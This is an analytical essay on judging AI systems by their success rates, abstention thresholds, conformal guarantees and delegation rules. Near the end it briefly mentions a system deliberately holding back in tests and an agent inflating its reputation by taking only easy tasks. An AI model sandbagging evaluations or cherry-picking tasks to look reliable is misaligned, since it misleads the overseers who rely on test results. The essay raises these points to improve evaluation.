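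The rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems tried. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which hardly changes the rate. For 42% of the results, it had published a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

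The number of attempts also helps in estimating how much computing time each result required. According to OpenAI, the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from one prompt to one agent. But OpenAI tried nearly 11 problems for each result it published, so if the failures took as long as the successes, it used about 32 hours per published result. The most famous result in the collection, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie, came from a different procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more computing time, so it shouldn't count as an example of what three hours can achieve.

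Sometimes a list that the developer didn't write can stand in for the missing number. The October results include solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that AI models ranked as most important on one website's list of open problems. So the model solved at least 18% of those 500, however many it tried. That is about twice its average rate, so the successes weren't all on obscure problems like most of those in Aletheia's Erdős results.

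A success rate also means little unless we know how people chose the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that the October rate is lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model may have done worse, or the October problems may have been harder.

Even with both totals, we can't tell whether the model could separate its correct proofs from its incorrect ones. It might have presented 372 proofs as correct and marked the other 3,600 or so problems as unsolved, which would be excellent selection. Or it might have presented proofs of all 4,000 as correct, leaving people and proof-checking software to find the valid ones. A mathematician using the model without those checks would get correct proofs in the first case and mostly incorrect ones in the second. To distinguish the two cases, a reader needs the number of proofs that the model presented as correct.

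### Pull requests

Software developers often judge coding agents by their pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. AIDev-pop is a public dataset of thousands of AI-written pull requests to popular open-source projects. In this dataset, OpenAI's Codex has high acceptance rates for most kinds of task, while Copilot's pull requests attract the most discussion from reviewers. People decided which jobs each agent got, so these results do not reliably rank the agents.

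Suppose two agents are equally good. Each gets 90% of its documentation changes accepted and 50% of its new features. If developers give the first agent 80 documentation changes and 20 features, its acceptance rate is 82%. If they give the second agent 20 documentation changes and 80 features, its rate is 58%. Comparing the agents on one kind of task at a time would remove this difference, unless developers also gave one of them the easier features.

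Work that never becomes a pull request would still be left out. Suppose an agent writes 100 features, and 50 of them work. One developer submits all 100, and maintainers accept the 50 that work, for an acceptance rate of 50%. Another developer tests the features first and submits 55, of which 48 work, for an acceptance rate of 87%. The agent did the same work for both. A dataset of pull requests has no record of the 45 features the second developer threw away, so its acceptance rates reflect both how well agents write code and how their users choose what to submit.

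### Four counts and a forced sample

A report on a system's successes should give the number of tasks offered, attempted, submitted and correct. The share of all offered tasks that end in a correct result is then

correct / offered = (attempted / offered) × (submitted / attempted) × (correct / submitted).

For the first version of Aletheia on First Proof, this is 10/10 × 6/10 × 4/6, or 40%. For Google's strictest pair of filters, it is 39/174 × 12/39 × 0.53, or just under 4%. About half of the patches that pass those filters work, but more than 90% of the bugs have no patch for a developer to review.

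The report should also say who picked the tasks at each stage and how many attempts each task got. This is easiest if the system records these details as it works. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes AutoMath, a program that searches for open problems and chooses which to attempt. AutoMath keeps a registry of every problem attempted, with a folder for each, so its users can count the failures as well as the published proofs.

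These four counts still don't show what the picker rejected. To find out, someone has to check tasks that the system declined or answers that it withheld, as radiologists did when they read the mammograms that an AI had labelled normal. Google's researchers could run their agent on every rejected bug because a test marked the results automatically. If experts have to mark the results, they can check a random sample.

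When good solutions are rare, experts have to check a fairly large sample of the rejected answers. Suppose they had graded 50 of the 488 Erdős answers that Aletheia rejected and found no good solutions. At 95% confidence, the rejected answers could still have included as many as 27 good solutions, about twice the 13 that Aletheia accepted. The experts would have needed to grade about 100, again finding no good ones, to be reasonably sure that Aletheia accepted more good solutions than it rejected.

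## Is the choice reliable enough to decide what to delegate?

Suppose an owner has 1,000 jobs, can run only 200, and lets the system take the 200 it is most confident about. The number that succeed depends on base skill and discrimination. Assume a base skill of 35%, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate on the hard coding jobs described earlier. Assume also that the system's confidence follows one bell curve for the jobs it would complete and another, equally wide, for the jobs it would fail.

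Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

discrimination = Φ(d / √2).

The owner sets a cutoff t, measured from the centre of the failure curve, so that the system accepts a fifth of the jobs:

0.35 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 0.65 × [1 − Φ(t)] = 0.20.

The first term is the share of all jobs that the system accepts and completes. Dividing it by 0.20, the share of jobs accepted, gives selective accuracy. GPT-5.2-Codex had a discrimination of 0.62 before starting those jobs, which gives a d of 0.43 and a t of 1.01. The first term is then 0.0985, so 49% of the accepted jobs succeed. With a discrimination of 0.90, d is 1.81, t is 1.80, and 88% of the accepted jobs succeed.

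| Discrimination | d | Success rate of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.62 | 0.43 | 49% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 73% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 88% |

A discrimination of 0.62 gives the owner about 40% more completed jobs than picking at random, even though the score looks barely better than chance. Half of the picked jobs still fail.

Real confidence scores needn't follow bell curves. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways and had a base skill of 34.8%. On the 23% of cases it was most confident about, it was right 64% of the time. In the bell-curve model, that corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.75, which would predict 76% accuracy on the most confident 8% of cases, but the actual accuracy was 86%. The calculation is only a rough guide, and an owner with enough results should use the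 measured risk–coverage curve instead.

### What the stakes change

Under Chow's rule, the owner also has to consider the least promising job accepted. When the system accepts its top 20% of jobs, that job has a 43% chance of success at a discrimination of 0.62 and a 73% chance at 0.90. The next table shows the results for 1,000 jobs when the owner instead sets the threshold by Chow's rule. As before, a success gains B and a failure loses L.

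| Stakes | Threshold | Result at 0.62 | Result at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = B | 0.5 | Accepts 7% of jobs, gains 7B | Accepts 32% of jobs, gains 181B |
| L = 9B | 0.9 | Accepts practically nothing | Accepts 9.5% of jobs, gains 50B |

When a failure loses nine times what a success gains, the weaker signal almost never justifies an attempt, and the stronger signal justifies only half as many attempts as in the first table. An owner who still let the system with the stronger signal attempt its top 20% of jobs would lose 33B, even though 88% of those attempts would succeed.

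*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies the same choice for an agent that can act on its own prediction or refer the decision to a person, in work such as loan approval, demand forecasting and content moderation. It finds that overconfident models make decisions they should refer to a person, while underconfident models refer decisions they could handle themselves.

### Setting a threshold from test results

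An owner who doesn't trust a system's stated probabilities can choose the threshold from results on test tasks. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives a method for this called selection with guaranteed risk. The owner first picks a maximum failure rate and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it.

1. Run the system on m test tasks and sort them by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the n tasks it accepts and the k failures among them.
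3. Find the failure rate b at which k or fewer failures in n tasks would have a probability of only δ / log₂ m. This is the upper bound on the true failure rate.
4. If b is below the maximum, try a looser threshold. If not, try a stricter one. Halve the remaining range each time.

With 5,000 test tasks, the search tries 13 thresholds. Each try is another chance for a bad threshold to look good by luck, so step 3 divides δ by the number of tries.

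With this method, a network that misclassified 6.5% of CIFAR-10 images could classify 79% of them with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, at 99.9% confidence. On fresh images, 0.92% of the answers it chose to give were wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, only 21% of the images could be classified with a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%.

The guarantee holds even if the system's confidence is uninformative. If confidence ranks the tasks poorly, the system ends up declining nearly all of them. For the guarantee to hold, the test tasks and the later tasks must be independent draws from the same source.

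Conformal risk control makes a different promise. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes the original algorithm, which needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The owner chooses the loosest threshold at which

(total loss on n test tasks + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next task. If the loss is 1 for a task the system attempts and fails, and α is 10%, the threshold may allow up to 19 failures in 199 test tasks. The expected loss on the next task is then at most 10%, provided the order of the tasks carries no information.

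That limit applies to the share of *all* tasks that the system attempts and fails. A system that accepted a tenth of its tasks and failed every one would meet it. Most owners care about selective risk, the share of attempted tasks that fail. This can rise as the threshold gets stricter, for example when the most confident answer is wrong. Angelopoulos warns that the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that can rise in this way.

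His solution is to score an accepted failure as 1, an accepted success as 0 and a declined task as α. The average score is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. The guarantee is looser by

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the furthest the threshold can move, counted in tasks, when the owner removes one task from the data. If α is 10%, n is 500 and K averages 5, the guaranteed maximum is 11.8% instead of 10%. A good ranking keeps K small. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also finds that the excess shrinks as the test set grows, and that it rises only logarithmically with the number of thresholds considered.

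The conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible test sets, so an unlucky owner may get a threshold whose risk is well over the limit. Selection with guaranteed risk limits the chance of this happening. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal control to an agent that operates a phone, and the user sets the limit on how often the actions it carries out are harmful.

### How much the system must decline

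No method can guarantee a low failure rate without declining enough tasks. If the base failure rate is μ and the target is α, the system must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its tasks, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, explains. The formula follows from the perfect-ordering bound described earlier.

The coding agent's failure rate, μ, is 65%. To lower it to 10% on the jobs it accepts, the agent would have to decline 61% of all jobs even if it ranked them perfectly. In the bell-curve model, it would have to decline 82% at a discrimination of 0.90 and nearly all of them at 0.62.

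Kotte tried to certify confidence thresholds for six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. For target failure rates of 20% or lower, the most successful of three statistical methods certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. Most of the rest had base failure rates far above the target.

### Three hundred successes for a 1% limit

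Even a system that never fails in testing needs a long record before its owner can promise a low failure rate. If the true rate is b, the chance of no failures in n accepted tasks is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

| Accepted tasks with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
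| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 300 accepted tasks if none fail, and about 475 if one does. If 13 thresholds are tried, as in the search above, it takes about 550 with no failures. A system that accepts a fifth of its tasks would need 1,500 offers to accept 300. Good systems will often fail this test, because even one with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of 300 successes in a row.

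The 300 tasks also have to be independent. Developers often run an agent many times on the same few tasks, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied models that judge finished agent runs. In one collection of web tasks, 512 runs of 32 tasks contained about as much information as 39 independent runs. Under a standard guarantee, the judge could decide 98% of the runs, with at most a 5% chance that its error rate would exceed 20%. When the researchers redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the draws.

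A rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in all ten runs of each of 30 tasks and ρ is 0.8, its 300 successes count as about 37 independent successes. This raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 1% to 8%.

### Where guarantees fail

As described earlier, a single threshold can fail when the mix of tasks gets harder, and this is true even of thresholds that come with a guarantee. In July 2026, Salem and colleagues set thresholds for a 10% error limit using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested the thresholds on a mix in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, errors exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Using a separate threshold for each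 level of difficulty reduced this to zero for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 11% for Gemma-3-4B.

Defining difficulty by each model's own confidence could have exaggerated the problem, but a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials when difficulty was defined by another model's confidence.

Salem and colleagues' full method combines thresholds for the whole set and for groups within it, and adjusts for the number of groups tested. On the original mix of questions, it reduced Qwen's error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, but it also reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%. Most of the added safety came from answering fewer questions. When a single threshold answered the same share of questions, the worst-affected group exceeded 10% errors in 1% of trials, the same as with the full method. Salem and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that their method automatically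 finds a safe share of questions to answer.

The trials compare the 10% limit with the error rate in a test sample, which can exceed 10% by chance even when the true rate is lower. So although Qwen's single threshold failed in 11% of trials when the mix didn't change, this doesn't prove that the guarantee was broken.

Even with a stable mix, a low average failure rate can hide a group the system serves badly. Suppose it accepts 900 routine requests and fails 54, and accepts 100 requests in a less common language and fails 40. Its overall failure rate is 9.4%, within a 10% limit, but the rate for requests in the less common language is 40%. In Salem and colleagues' tests, an ordinary single threshold left at least one difficulty group above the limit in 70% to 96% of trials.

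Larger changes are worse. When Kotte moved thresholds between datasets, the target was exceeded in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result helped with gradual changes but not with sudden ones like these.

Rewording the prompt can also break a guarantee. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7% to 20%. Setting a new threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. The threshold should also be reset after the model is updated or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. In the most extreme case, compression cut Gemma's coverage from 29% to 6% after the researchers had reset the threshold.

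All of these methods also need someone to decide what counts as a failure. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the test labels at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 9%, because correct answers marked as wrong made every threshold seem unsafe. A lenient grader makes a system seem safer than it is. If the grader passes half of all failures, a measured failure rate of 10% is really 20%. If a system behaves differently in tests, for instance by deliberately holding back, its test results may be a poor guide to its later work.

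Finally, a limit on the failure rate treats all failures alike. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) instead assumes that wrongly supporting a scientific claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. The difference in harm can be much larger for other kinds of tasks. If 1% of jobs fail and one failure in a hundred costs $1 million, these $1 million failures cost an average of $100 per job. To show that they happen in fewer than one job in 10,000, the owner would need about 30,000 jobs without one.

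### When declining more makes things worse

An owner who is unhappy with a system's results may tell it to decline more tasks. Doku's theorem describes when this works. Raising the confidence threshold from a to b removes the tasks with confidence between a and b. Selective accuracy improves or stays the same only if the system succeeds on those tasks no more often than on the tasks above b. If this holds for every a and b, declining more tasks never lowers selective accuracy.

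Suppose a system accepts 100 tasks. It completes 90% of the 20 it is least confident about and 80% of the other 80, or 82% overall. Declining those 20 would lower its completion rate to 80%. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, as Doku says, but an owner can check its condition by grouping past results by confidence level.

Doku's more useful contribution is to distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Sometimes a system has too little data about a case, such as a new customer, and sometimes it has plenty of data but the world has changed. A confidence score based on the amount of data can detect the first problem but not the second.

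When a system predicted film ratings by new users, its average error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as it declined up to a quarter of the predictions. When it predicted later ratings from earlier ones, declining 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but declining 25% raised it to 1.035. The system was most confident about people and films with many past ratings, and those ratings could be out of date. Measuring confidence by the agreement among five models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one small rise along the way. These differences are small, but they show that declining more predictions can remove the more accurate ones.

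### When a weak signal is worth having

A weak signal can still save money when failures are cheap and easy to detect. Suppose a completed coding job is worth $10, and each attempt costs $3, including an automatic test that catches every failure. A job is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 30%. A system with a base skill of 35% would make a $500 profit by attempting all of 1,000 such jobs. In the bell-curve model, if that system had a discrimination of 0.62, it would decline about a third of the jobs, and profit would rise to about $680.

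Suppose a completed job is worth $100, an undetected failure costs $900, and a person can catch every failure for $20 per job. The table gives the profit from 1,000 jobs with the best threshold in each case.

| Discrimination | No checking | Checking every attempted job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0 | $15,000 |
| 0.62 | About $0 | $15,100 |
| 0.90 | $5,000 | $21,300 |

Checking is worth much more than selection here. Even a system that picks at random earns three times as much with checks as the best selector earns without them. Selection helps decide which jobs are worth the cost of an attempt and a check, but only the strong signal adds much. If nobody can check the result at a reasonable price, only the first column applies, and the weak signal is worth almost nothing.

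Automated judges can do some of the checking. Gan and colleagues trained a small model that could decide 30% of runs in one set of customer-service tasks and 59% in a set of web tasks, with at most 10% errors. At six minutes per review, this would save about 30 and 59 hours per thousand runs. But all of these decisions were rejections. The model could rarely approve runs within a practical error limit, so a person still had to review the work that the owner might want to use. On one large set of code repairs, no judge could decide any runs within the limit, because success depended on hidden tests that the record of the run didn't include.

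### Proposals for delegating work

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, bases delegation on the task as well as on trust in the system. Its criteria for the task include how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether the effects are reversible, as they are when a system drafts an email but not when it sends one.

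Their main safety rule is that a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a task is too subjective or expensive to check, the delegator splits it into smaller parts until each can be checked, for example by an automated test. This relies less on the system's own choice, which is sensible given how weak agents' forecasts have been. But parts that are each correct may not work together, and the risk of missing a failure grows with the number of parts. If ten necessary steps each have an independent 1% chance of an undetected failure, the whole job has nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

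Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. In areas such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. The system may automatically give a failed subtask to another agent if the subtask is reversible, but it must stop or call in a person if the subtask is irreversible and critical. Short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can skip the procedure, because negotiation and verification could take more effort than the task justifies.

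*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty. It examines whether a system is aligned enough for a particular decision, and argues that full automation may be unwise even when the system is capable.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to build public reputations from their past work, but they recognise that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. This would help, but an agent could still pick the easiest legal documents, so each credential would also need the four counts and the forced sample described earlier.
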